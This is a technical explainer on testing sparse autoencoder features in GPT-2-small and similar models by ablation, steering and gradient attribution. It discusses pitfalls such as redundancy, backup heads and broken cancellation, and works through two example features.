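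The feature's maximum activation is a sensible unit for steering strength, because features differ widely in how strongly they fire. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-2-small away from toxic text by subtracting features from Bloom's dictionaries for layers 5 and 10, at 0.5 to 2.5 times their maximum activation. They compared subtracting on every token, on every token of an input that activates the feature somewhere, and only on the tokens that activate it. The last is closest to ablation, except that it subtracts the same amount however strongly the feature fires.

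Strong steering produces vectors that never occur in the model's normal use. If a residual-stream vector has length 100, adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 makes it about 102 long, and normalisation then shrinks the original contents by 2%. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 200 makes it about 224 long, and normalisation shrinks the original contents to 45% of their usual size. The model's prediction may then change because information about the text has been lost, whatever the feature means.

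In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, strongly steering every token made GPT-2-small's text much less fluent. Anthropic reports a "sweet spot" of strengths beyond which steering damages a model's other abilities. Testing several strengths, starting well below the maximum activation, is therefore better than testing one. An effect that appears at low strength and grows steadily is more convincing than one that appears only when the text is becoming incoherent.

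The best strength also varies between features. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on Gemma 2 and chose one for each feature. To avoid inflating the score, they chose the strength using some of the generated responses and calculated the score on the rest.

Steering needs its own controls. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steer every feature of a Gemma 3 model on the same 12 prompts, at plus and minus twice the feature's peak activation. Three samples per prompt at each setting give 72 steered texts, which a language model compares with 36 unsteered ones. Using the same prompts for every feature makes it easier to distinguish a feature's particular effect from the general effects of steering. For GPT-2-small, it would be worth steering with random vectors of the same length as a further control. Measuring next-token probabilities is also more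 sensitive than judging the model's generated text, which often rambles even without steering.

The direct effect on each logit grows in proportion to the strength, so at a high enough strength the tokens with the highest logit weights tend to take over the output. This is especially true at layer 11, where only one block remains to process the change. Seeing those tokens in the text confirms the logit weight calculation but adds little new evidence. Effects on other tokens, or on the subject of a whole passage, are more informative.

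### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating every active feature in a prompt takes one extra run of the model per feature. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all of the effects at once. Let F be the chosen measure, such as the log-probability of the target token. Its gradient at a position, ∇F, is a vector of 768 numbers that gives the rate at which F changes when each number in the residual stream changes. For a small edit Δx,

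F(x + Δx) − F(x) ≈ Δx · ∇F

Zero ablation makes the edit −a_j d_j at each position, so the estimated effect is

attribution_j = −Σ_τ a_j,τ (d_j · ∇_τ F)

where τ runs over the edited positions. One forward pass gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives all the gradients. After that, each feature needs only a few dot products. For steering with strength s, the corresponding estimate is s (d_j · ∇F) at each steered position.

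In the invented example, suppose d_j · ∇F is 0.010 for the thanks feature. Its activation is 20, so the attribution is −0.20, close to the measured −0.22. If d_j · ∇F is 0.007 for the control feature, whose activation is 5, the attribution is −0.035, close to the measured −0.034.

The multiplication has to be done separately for each prompt, before averaging. For example, if the activation is 20 and d_j · ∇F is 0.01 on one prompt, and the activation is 0 and d_j · ∇F is 0.05 on another, the attributions are −0.20 and 0, which average −0.10. Using the average activation, 10, and the average d_j · ∇F, 0.03, would instead give −0.30. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two calculations is the covariance of the activation and the gradient, which tends to be large for features that rarely fire.

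The estimate assumes that F changes linearly, which fails when the edit is large or the model is already near a limit. Suppose the model gives the target a probability of 0.99, and a feature adds 6 to the target's logit and nothing to the others. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that logit is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the attribution is −0.06. Actually removing the 6 would lower the probability to about 0.20, a log-probability change of −1.61. The gradient is small because slightly lowering the logit would barely change the probability. Attention has the same problem when a head already puts nearly all of its weight on one token.

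Attribution is therefore most useful for screening. In Guo and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it matched the direction of the effect for about 92% of the ablations that changed the log-probability of the correct answer, which is accurate enough to produce a shortlist. The shortlisted features then need a real ablation, as do a few features with low attributions, in case the gradient missed an effect.

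The formula doesn't work for KL divergence, which is zero without an edit and never negative. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero, so every feature would get an attribution of zero. *The information geometry of large language models* instead uses the second-order term of the approximation, ½ Δxᵀ G Δx, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the whole prediction is to each direction in the stream. Because this term is quadratic, halving a small edit cuts the estimated KL divergence to a quarter, while the estimated change in log-probability falls only by half.

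## What ablation results do and do not prove

An ablation result covers one feature on particular prompts. People usually want to draw broader conclusions from it, such as that the model uses the feature for a certain purpose or doesn't use it at all. Whether the result supports such a conclusion depends on whether the effect matched the prediction and on what else could have caused it.

### When the predicted effect appears

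The indirect-object task is a clear example of a correct prediction. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on GPT-2-small's residual stream at layer 9, using only the last token of each prompt, where the model has to produce a name. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature fired strongly when that name was the correct answer (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly or not at all when it was the giver's name (0 to 7).

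If the model uses the "Mary" feature to answer "Mary", ablating it should lower the logit difference when Mary is the answer and have little effect on other prompts. Munigety ablated ten such features, one at a time, at the last token. The logit difference fell by 0.67 on average on prompts with the matching answer and hardly changed on the others. The model's usual difference is 3.73, so a fall of 0.67 cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 42 to 1 to about 21 to 1.

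The lack of an effect on the other prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features barely fire there and zero ablation barely changes the residual stream. A stronger test would ablate other active features of similar size on the same prompts. If ablating those also had an effect of about 0.67, the result would be little evidence about names.

Even with good controls, an ablation that has the predicted effect doesn't show that the model uses exactly the feature's decoder direction. Suppose later blocks use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, and a feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 10. Ablating it removes (6, 8) from the stream. Removing the 6 changes the prediction as expected, but removing the 8, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the squared length, has no effect. Any feature whose decoder direction overlaps enough with a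 direction the model uses will pass this test, which is a reason to compare the feature with others that have similar decoder directions.

The ablation results support the conclusion that the feature helps the model produce the right name on these prompts. They do not show that it could produce the name by itself, which would need to be tested with steering.

### What a small effect means

Munigety also ablated several name features at once:

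| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Prompts with the right name ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task without being necessary for it, and that the network has redundant ways to find the name. The first claim is well supported, but the table is weak evidence for redundancy. The ten features in the published list respond to ten different names, so probably only one or two of the fifteen ablated features fire strongly on any one prompt, and removing the rest changes little. The experiment is therefore closer to removing one relevant feature per prompt than to removing fifteen.

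Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here. A typical prompt starts with a margin of 3.7, so a loss of 0.7 can't change which answer scores higher. An accuracy of 98.4% is consistent with one error in 64 prompts, in which case the whole drop comes from a single prompt.

The effect is also small because the fifteen features together explain only 30.7% of the vector's variance, while the full SAE explains 99.7%. Ablating them leaves most of the later blocks' input at that position in place.

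The paper's best-known result is a correlation of −0.56 between a feature's selectivity and its ablation effect. Selectivity is the feature's average activation when the name is the answer divided by its average activation when the name is the giver. The features for "Sid" and "Eve" had selectivities of 322 and 165 and ablation effects of 0.34 and 0.30, while the feature for "Jane" had a selectivity of 19 and an effect of 1.16.

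With ten features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Without "Sid" and "Eve", the correlation weakens to −0.24. The individual effects are also unstable. Later in the same paper, the average effect on the original wording is 0.89 instead of 0.67, and the effect for "Sid" is 0.85 instead of 0.34.

There was little reason to expect the ratio to predict the ablation effect. A ratio of 322 mostly reflects a denominator close to zero, because the feature barely activates when Sid is the giver. The effect of ablation on prompts where Sid is the answer depends on the numerator, the decoder direction, and how later blocks process the feature's output. A very selective feature therefore need not have a large effect, but the evidence that more selective features have smaller effects is weak.

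These figures may not carry over to Bloom's dictionaries. Munigety trained a much smaller SAE, with 1,024 features, on 2,000 prompts from a single task. Because the training was so narrow, three features outside the top ten were the most active on eight names that the SAE had not seen.

### Why a null result doesn't show that a feature is unused

Some null results have simple causes, such as a feature that didn't fire on the prompts or a measure that ignores the affected tokens. Redundancy is harder to rule out. Suppose a later block adds 3 to the logit of " Mary" if feature A or feature B is active, and both are:

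| Ablated | Addition to the logit of " Mary" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Ablating either of two features alone can have no effect even when the model depends on the pair. This is likely with SAEs because feature splitting can spread one concept over several features, and the error term may contain another part of it.

In this example both routes are active in the normal run. GPT-2-small also has routes that become active only after an ablation. Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect-object task, a few attention heads in blocks 9 and 10, which they call name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled all of the name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally do little, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead.

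Backup heads make a small ablation effect hard to interpret. If a feature feeds the name mover heads, ablating it may cause the backup heads to compensate, and the experimenter sees only the net change.

Compensation can also come from heads that oppose the prediction. In Munigety's tests, head 7 in block 10 pushed against the correct name. If that push grows with the strength of the prediction, ablating a feature that supports the name also weakens the push, so the logit difference falls by less than the feature was contributing.

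Comparing the measured effect of an ablation with the direct effect calculated from the logit weights can reveal compensation. If the calculated effect is a 0.8 drop in a logit difference and the measured drop is 0.3, the later blocks supplied the other 0.5. Repeating the ablation with the later heads' outputs fixed at their normal values shows how much of that 0.5 came from the heads.

Features that are redundant in the normal run need to be ablated in groups. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this on Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. In one task, the prompt attaches labels to trigger words, and the model has to give the label for a new list of words. Nine features of a TopK SAE were active on at least 90% of the examples. Ablating all nine at the last token reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, they ablated nine other features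 that fired about as often and as strongly, and accuracy averaged 93.6% over 20 trials.

The result shows that the nine features matter for the task as a group, but not that each one does. The size of the effect also varied with the type of SAE. With a ReLU SAE, ablating 25 features chosen the same way left accuracy at 76.5%.

A null result is most useful as an upper limit on the feature's effect. If the 95% confidence interval for the average change in log-probability runs from −0.02 to 0.01, the feature's separate contribution on prompts of that kind is probably very small. To conclude that GPT-2-small does not use the feature, one would also have to rule out that other components duplicate its effect or compensate when it is ablated, and that it matters on other kinds of text.

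### Large effects from broken cancellation

A large effect is no easier to interpret, because the features with the largest effects can be the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features on GPT-2's residual stream after block 6, using a different random seed for each. They ranked the features in each SAE by how much ablating them raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

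The cause is a single direction in the residual stream that accounts for about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations at this layer, mainly because the vector at the first position of a text is much larger than the others. Without the first position, the share falls to about 4%. Any SAE trained on these vectors has to reconstruct that direction accurately, and a TopK SAE can do so in many ways.

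Suppose one of the large vectors is (300, 0, 0). A TopK SAE might represent it with two features whose decoder directions are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 250. Their contributions, (150, 200, 0) and (150, −200, 0), sum to exactly (300, 0, 0). An SAE from another training run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Its reconstruction is just as good, but each feature in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the other.

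Now consider what ablation does to the first SAE:

| Ablated | What remains | Squared error outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (300, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First feature | (150, −200, 0) | 40,000 |
| Second feature | (150, 200, 0) | 40,000 |
| Both | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Removing one feature leaves a large value in the second coordinate, which was zero in the original vector. The model has probably never processed a vector like this, and its predictions get worse. Keeping the error term doesn't help, because subtracting (150, 200, 0) from the original vector leaves the same (150, −200, 0).

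Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by splitting each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. Ablating the top 50 features of one GPT-2 SAE one at a time raised the loss by a total of 4.83 nats. The total was 4.71 nats when they removed only the perpendicular parts, which normally cancel, and 0.06 nats when they removed only the parts along the dominant direction.

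If features overlap heavily with the dominant direction, removing them together does less harm than their separate effects imply. When the researchers ablated all 455 features with unusually high overlap at once, the loss rose by 2.39 nats, half the sum of the increases from ablating the top 50 one at a time.

### Which dictionaries are affected

An L1 penalty discourages this kind of cancellation. In the example, the two features have a total activation of 500, while a single feature with the direction (1, 0, 0) would need only 300. TopK limits how many features fire but puts no price on how strongly, so both solutions cost the same. For GPT-2, the share of features that recurred in another training run was as follows:

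| SAE type | 50 largest ablation effects | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| BatchTopK | 17.5% | 42.6% |
| JumpReLU | 11.5% | 42.8% |
| Gated | 11.0% | 41.1% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 100% | 78.0% |

Adding a penalty on activation size to the TopK SAEs raised the figure for the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this is good evidence that the lack of a penalty causes the problem.

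Bloom's dictionaries use ReLU and an L1 penalty, so their largest ablation effects are probably much more reproducible than those of a plain TopK SAE. However, a reproducible feature can still help to rebuild the dominant direction. In the TopK SAEs with the added penalty, 73% of the top 50 still had a moderate overlap with that direction. The penalty had mostly made different runs divide the direction up in similar ways.

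OpenAI's GPT-2-small dictionaries use TopK, but they rescale every vector to a standard length before encoding it, so the first position no longer dominates. Delisle and Tan confirmed this from the reconstruction error. They did not measure whether the features with the largest ablation effects recur.

The first position is the main thing to check when ablating features in GPT-2-small. When the researchers left it out of the loss used for ranking, 70% of the top 50 features recurred, without any retraining. Much of the damage behind the original ranking must therefore have been to predictions at that position. The researchers also dropped every feature whose decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1 or more with the dominant direction. This removed 2.3% of the active features, and 77.5% of the new top 50 recurred. These more trustworthy effects were also much smaller,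 averaging 0.013 nats compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

The choice of reference value also matters. When each positive activation was replaced with another positive activation of the same feature instead of with zero, 83% of the resulting top 50 recurred. One likely reason is that the first-position vector is nearly the same in every text. If a feature fires mainly at that position, the replacement is close to the original activation, so the cancellation remains.

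Features with broken cancellation also tend to have poor descriptions. Delisle and Tan scored descriptions with a form of detection in which guessing gives 0.5. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small tested them, the 100 GPT-2 features with the largest effects scored 0.47 and 100 random ones scored 0.75. When the models swapped roles, the gap was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.71. A feature with a huge ablation effect but no recognisable pattern in its examples is therefore suspect, since it may have no function worth naming.

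### Why activation statistics do not determine effects

Some researchers skip ablation and choose features by how closely their activations track the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that such statistics don't, in general, determine what effect an intervention will have.

Suppose the two coordinates of a residual stream are always equal on natural text, and a feature contributes only to the first. Three different models might turn this stream into a logit:

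| Logit | When the stream is (5, 5) | After ablation changes it to (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | 5 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 2.5 |
| First coordinate | 5 | 0 |

The three models behave identically on natural text, so every correlation between the feature and the logit is the same in each. But ablating the feature lowers the logit by 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on the model. Ablation produces a vector that never occurs in natural text, so observing a model on natural text can't show how it would respond to that vector.

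The proof covers statistics computed only from activations and outputs on observed text. With GPT-2-small's weights available, a researcher can do better by computing gradients or running the ablation. Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with a linear probe, a regression of the correct answer's log-probability on how far the last token's vector points along the feature's decoder direction. They then checked which method gave the right sign for single-feature ablations:

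| Models | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with Bloom's dictionary | 92% | 21% |
| Range over all four models | 91–97% | 17–35% |

The probe scored 21%, lower than a coin toss would, in a comparison that counts a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that fires only on earlier tokens. In 37% of the GPT-2 cases in a related analysis, the probe predicted little or no effect where the gradient indicated a larger one. A probe that read every position would miss fewer of these effects.

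The probe also greatly overestimated the size of effects. For 90 feature-task pairs in GPT-2, the response to a small amount of steering was typically less than 1% of what the probe implied. Gradients matched the response almost exactly, as they should for small edits. When the researchers steered by a feature's maximum activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that strength, most gradient estimates were off by more than half.

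An example from Gemma 2 9B shows how activation statistics can lead to the wrong feature. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter the size of the first. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

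Gradients share the main weakness of single ablations. In the example with features A and B, either feature alone is enough to produce " Mary", so slightly weakening one changes nothing and its gradient is zero. A correct sign is also weak evidence of what a feature means, since a feature that disturbs the whole prediction can also have an effect with the correct sign.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

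A feature can respond reliably to a concept without making the model talk about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Hoang and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that successful steering depends on which kind of feature the researcher picks. Guo and colleagues, citing the same work, say that a feature rarely does both well.

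The distinction changes what we should expect from an ablation. The layer-0 feature for "Heath" almost certainly detects the name. Removing it would take away much of the information about which word the model has just read, and might lower the probability of " Ledger" as the next token. The feature could therefore matter even if ablating it doesn't lower the probability of " Heath", the token with the highest logit weight.

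Ablation can help distinguish input features from output features. Ablating an input feature affects the tokens that usually follow the concept, while ablating an output feature affects tokens that express the concept itself. For some concepts, these tokens overlap. A text about cooking, for example, is likely to continue with more words about cooking.

### Controlling the indirect-object task

If a set of features represents the names in the indirect-object task, changing those features should change the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on GPT-2-small. They used labels for the names and their positions to build a reference dictionary for the task, and editing its features controlled the answer well. SAEs trained without labels, on the task's prompts or on OpenWebText,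 also had interpretable features for the task, but editing them gave less control. One problem was that the SAEs could miss a concept the model relies on because a slightly larger concept in the activations overshadowed it.

Delisle and Tan ran a similar test with few features. They took a prompt with one answer and copied in the activations of five features from a prompt with another answer. The edit counted as a success if the model then ranked the new answer above the original, and if copying from a control prompt with the original answer did not change the ranking. When they chose the five from the features with the largest ablation effects in their GPT-2 dictionaries, the edit succeeded on 0.4% of examples. After they excluded features that overlap with the dominant direction, it succeeded on 12.3%.

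The figure may be low because the names are spread over more than five features, because the list of 50 that the researchers chose from left out the relevant ones, or because the edit is too weak. Strength mattered in a related test, where the researchers tried to change the model's choice between "is" and "are". Copying five well-chosen features switched the verb in 9% of cases, and doubling the size of the edit raised this to 49%. If an edit fails to control the answer at one strength, that is therefore weak evidence that the features are irrelevant.

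### Effects that change with the context

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. If ablation lowers the target's log-probability by 0.3 on half of the prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the feature affects the prediction on every prompt.

Munigety found that a change of wording can alter a feature's effect without altering when it fires. The new prompts had the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The name features fired on them almost as strongly as before, and still perfectly separated prompts with the matching answer from prompts without the name. But the average ablation effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect for "Mary" fell only from 0.92 to 0.74, while the effect for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

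GPT-2-small could still do the task, and the name-mover heads contributed about as much as before. The model apparently relied less on these particular directions under the new wording. The SAE may partly explain this, since it was trained only on the original wording. If it reconstructed the new prompts less well, more of the information about the name would have been in the error term, where the ablation would not have removed it.

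Hoang and colleagues studied consistency on a much larger scale, though only in Gemma 2 2B. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every token's logit. They scaled each vector of changes to length 1 and compared the directions. For example, changes of (−0.3, −0.1) and (−0.6, −0.2) to two logits count as consistent because they point the same way, even though one is twice as large, while a change of (0.3, 0.1) points the opposite way.

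Most of the features came from a test about which country a city is in. One might expect a feature tied to such a fixed fact to have a stable effect. Very few did:

| SAE type | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

These counts depend on strict thresholds, and many features fitted none of the categories, including 4,760 of the 7,715 in the ReLU dictionary. Scaling every change to length 1 also gives contexts where ablation has hardly any effect as much weight as those where it has a strong effect. The comparison is stricter than most claims about a feature require. For example, ablation might lower the logit of " France" in every context while the other logits move differently each time. The claim that the feature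 promotes " France" could then be right, even though the whole pattern is inconsistent.

Hoang and colleagues also tested features involved in copying a word, applying a rule or translating from examples in the prompt. Of 239 selections across tasks and SAE types, only three had a consistent direction. One would expect this of a feature that helps the model copy, because ablating it should lower the logit of "apple" when the correct token is "apple", and the logit of "car" when it is "car". That effect may be perfectly regular even though no fixed list of tokens describes it. A better measure would be the log-probability of each prompt's correct token, reported prompt by prompt alongside the average.

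## Combining the evidence in two worked cases

It can be easy to describe when a feature fires but hard to describe its effect, or the reverse. Paulo and colleagues scored both kinds of description for features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, and found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing scores, which rate descriptions of when a feature fires, and the scores for descriptions of its effect.

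The two scores judge different descriptions of the same feature. A language model wrote the first from activating text, and a scorer tested it by fuzzing. For the second, the researchers amplified the feature on ten prompts and showed a model the next tokens whose probabilities rose most. They then had Gemma continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the amplification, and calculated an intervention score:

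S = average of [ log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text) ]

Here p is the probability that a scoring model assigns the description after reading the text. If "numbers" has a probability of 0.02 after an amplified text and 0.005 after a normal one, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Strong enough amplification would make any feature's effect obvious, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each feature until the average KL divergence reached a fixed target.

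The result comes from one layer of a model more than 70 times the size of GPT-2-small. Early layers showed little correlation because nearly all their intervention scores were low, and the last layer also showed little, for unclear reasons. Bloom's dictionaries may therefore show no negative correlation. But a fuzzing score is evidently a poor guide to whether a feature has a describable effect, so a low score is not a reason to skip the output tests.

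### Two halves of a characterisation

Feature 157 in one of the layer-32 Gemma dictionaries is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the inputs that activate it. Amplifying it makes the model write words associated with reputation, so an explainer only has to notice one group of words to describe the output. Yet the feature's detection score is only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which could be in a sentence about a restaurant or one about a senator. To describe those inputs, an explainer would have to work out when words about reputation are likely, which is much of what the model itself computes.

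A feature can detect one thing and promote another because its encoder vector and decoder direction are separate, and because GPT-2-small predicts the next token. For example, a feature that fires on "thanks" may improve the prediction by promoting " for", since a second "thanks" is unlikely to come next.

A full characterisation therefore states both when the feature fires and what it causes. Activating examples and test sentences provide evidence of when it fires. Ablation, steering and logit weights provide evidence of its effects, though logit weights cover only the direct effect on the logits.

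The two halves should also fit together. If the promoted tokens would make sense after the text that activates the feature, each half makes the other more plausible. If they wouldn't, one half may be wrong, or the feature may act mainly through later blocks.

### Feature 2896: the public record

The first case is feature 2896 in Bloom's layer-8 dictionary, which has no connection with the layer-0 "Heath" feature of the same index. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of it:

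- "mentions of current events and people", by gpt-3.5-turbo
- "punctuations and formatting symbols indicative of written text structure", by gpt-4o-mini

Neither has a score, and the page lists no activating examples. At a density of 0.711%, the feature would fire on about 22,400 tokens in the 24,576 passages Neuronpedia used, so examples must be easy to find by running the dictionary.

The logit weights have a much clearer theme than the descriptions:

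| Promoted | Weight | Suppressed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HAEL" | 0.99 | " womb" | −0.78 |
| " Rodrigo" | 0.95 | " girls" | −0.77 |
| " Mr" | 0.93 | " sisters" | −0.75 |
| " businessman" | 0.90 | " females" | −0.75 |
| "uterte" | 0.89 | " moms" | −0.75 |

All ten promoted tokens on the page fit men. "HAEL" is the end of "MICHAEL", and " Rodrigo" and "uterte" both fit Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines. Nine of the ten suppressed tokens refer to women, their bodies or their clothes. The exception is "redients", the end of "ingredients".

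In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin noticed the feature because it scored much higher for common boys' names than for girls' names. On closer inspection, they concluded that it was not a name-promoting feature. The 300 most common boys' names are not its most promoted tokens, and the other tokens it promotes include titles such as "Mr" and rarer men's names.

They then read the top activating examples and tried variations on a few prompts. Their impression was that the feature often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". They give no counts and word the finding as an opinion.

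### Which hypotheses survive

The feature's activation probably depends partly on punctuation, since gpt-4o-mini's description and Bloom and Lin's reading both mention it. But the feature can't respond to punctuation in general. If a tenth of the tokens in OpenWebText are punctuation, a feature that fires on 0.711% of all tokens fires on at most about 7% of punctuation tokens. gpt-4o-mini's description might name the right tokens, but it leaves out what distinguishes the few that activate the feature from the many that don't.

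"Current events and people" could describe some of that missing context. A comma after "he" usually occurs in text about a person, and a corpus of web pages contains a lot of news. But under this description, the feature would fire equally on a news story about a woman. The description also doesn't explain why the decoder direction separates words for men from words for women.

The hypothesis that the feature predicts men's names accounts for " Rodrigo" and " Theodore" but not for " businessman" or " preacher", and it doesn't explain the suppressed tokens. The tokens that aren't names are useful evidence because Bloom and Lin's test sets contained only names. They selected the feature for how it treats "Mary" and "John", and words such as " womb" and " sisters" also followed the same division. This isn't a fully independent check, because GPT-2-small's vectors for girls' names and other words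 for women probably have something in common.

Feature 2896 seems to fire on commas and full stops but promotes completely different tokens. The shared embedding that makes the "Heath" feature appear to predict its own name is therefore unlikely to explain which tokens feature 2896 promotes.

The evidence therefore best supports the view that feature 2896 fires on punctuation after a male pronoun and directly favours words for men over words for women. These two behaviours are consistent, because a text in which "he" has just appeared is more likely to continue with " Mr" than with " sisters".

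Two close alternatives remain for the first half. The feature might fire after any personal pronoun, including "she", although the logit weights make that less likely. Or it might fire throughout passages about men but most strongly on punctuation, in which case a list of top examples would show mostly punctuation.

### Testing when feature 2896 fires

Neither Neuronpedia's page nor Bloom and Lin's post reports an ablation of feature 2896, so logit weights are the only evidence for what the feature causes. The experiment proposed below, which has no results, would test both halves.

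The basic prompt is "The manager said he was tired. After his shift," and the paired version is "The manager said she was tired. After her shift,". Each pronoun is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so all the other tokens are in the same positions in both versions. A third version, which mentions nobody, is "The engine sounded rough. After the storm,".

Running the encoder on these prompts, before any ablation, would separate the hypotheses about when the feature fires:

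| Hypothesis | Final comma, "he" version | Final comma, "she" version | Final comma, no person | " shift", "he" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current events and people | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire | May fire |
| Punctuation and formatting | Fires | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Punctuation after any personal pronoun | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Punctuation after a male pronoun | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
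| Any text about a man | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |

The experiment needs perhaps 40 templates with different jobs, verbs and punctuation marks. The jobs should include some that GPT-2-small associates with men and some with women, because otherwise a feature for mechanics could be mistaken for a feature for men. Each prompt should begin with the start-of-text token and a neutral sentence or two.

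These prompts would show which description is right but not how often it holds. To measure precision, a researcher would sample the roughly 22,400 firing tokens across activation levels and count how many are punctuation after a male pronoun. To measure recall, the researcher could use a short program to find every punctuation mark that follows "he", "him" or "his" in the same sentence, then check how often the feature fires there.

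### Testing what feature 2896 causes

A natural measure for the second half is the logit difference between " he" and " she" after the final comma. Neither pronoun is in the feature's published lists of promoted and suppressed tokens, so the first step is to calculate their logit weights from the decoder direction. Their absence also means that the weight on " he" is at most 0.84, the weight of the tenth promoted token, and the weight on " she" is at least −0.74, the weight of the tenth suppressed token, so the gap is at most 1.58. If the activation were 10 and the normalisation divided by 20, ablating the feature would directly lower the logit difference by at most 0.79.

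The prompts contain two punctuation marks at which the feature might fire, the full stop after "tired" and the final comma. Ablating it at one of them at a time would show whether it affects the next token or stores information for later ones:

| Hypothesis | Ablate at the final comma of the "he" version | Ablate at the full stop of the "he" version |
|---|---|---|
| The feature has no role in gender | No more change than with controls | No more change than with controls |
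| It directly favours male words as the next token | " he" loses ground to " she" | Little change after the comma |
| It stores gender for later tokens | Little change after the comma | " he" loses ground to " she" after the comma |
| It favours only men's titles and names | " Mr" loses ground to " Mrs", but " he" keeps its lead over " she" | Little change after the comma |

The second and third hypotheses could both be true, in which case both ablations would lower the logit difference.

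Ablation can't test the "she" version if the feature doesn't fire there. Instead, the researcher can set the feature's activation on each token of the "she" version to its value on the matching token of the "he" version. If the feature affects the choice of pronoun, this should move the logit difference towards " he". Copying the values in the other direction should move it towards " she".

For controls, the researcher could ablate 19 other features that are active on the same tokens and whose ablation makes an edit of similar size. The logit difference between " Monday" and " Tuesday" should barely change. The researcher could reasonably write down beforehand a prediction that ablating feature 2896 on the "he" versions will lower the logit difference between " he" and " she" by at least 0.1 on average, and by more than ablating any of the 19 controls. If the effect varied between templates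 with a standard deviation of 0.3, 40 templates would give a standard error of about 0.05, just enough to distinguish a fall of 0.1 from zero.

GPT-2-small might use the feature even if the effect is small, because the words "he" and "his" are still in the prompt and attention heads in blocks 8 to 11 can read the gender directly from those positions. The model might rely more on what it stored at the punctuation when the prompt is longer and the pronoun is further away, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own prompts to test.

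### Feature 44256: identifier and public record

The second case has published interventions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for each of GPT-2-small's twelve attention layers and used them to study the indirect-object task. One of the features that mattered most was index 44256 in the layer-5 dictionary.

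| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt2-small |
| Dictionary release | gpt2sm-kk |
| Layer | 5 (5-att-kk on Neuronpedia) |
| Hook point | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` |
| Index | 44256 |

Each of the 12 heads in an attention layer produces 64 numbers, and a matrix W_O then turns all 768 into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The hook point for these SAEs is before W_O, so their input is the 768 numbers. To find the feature's direct effect on the logits, a researcher therefore has to multiply its decoder direction by W_O and then by the output matrix. Leaving out W_O would give a wrong result without an error message, because the vector has the same length either way.

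Dictionary width is a quick check on the layer. The dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152 features and the other ten have 24,576, so index 44256 exists only in layers 5 and 7.

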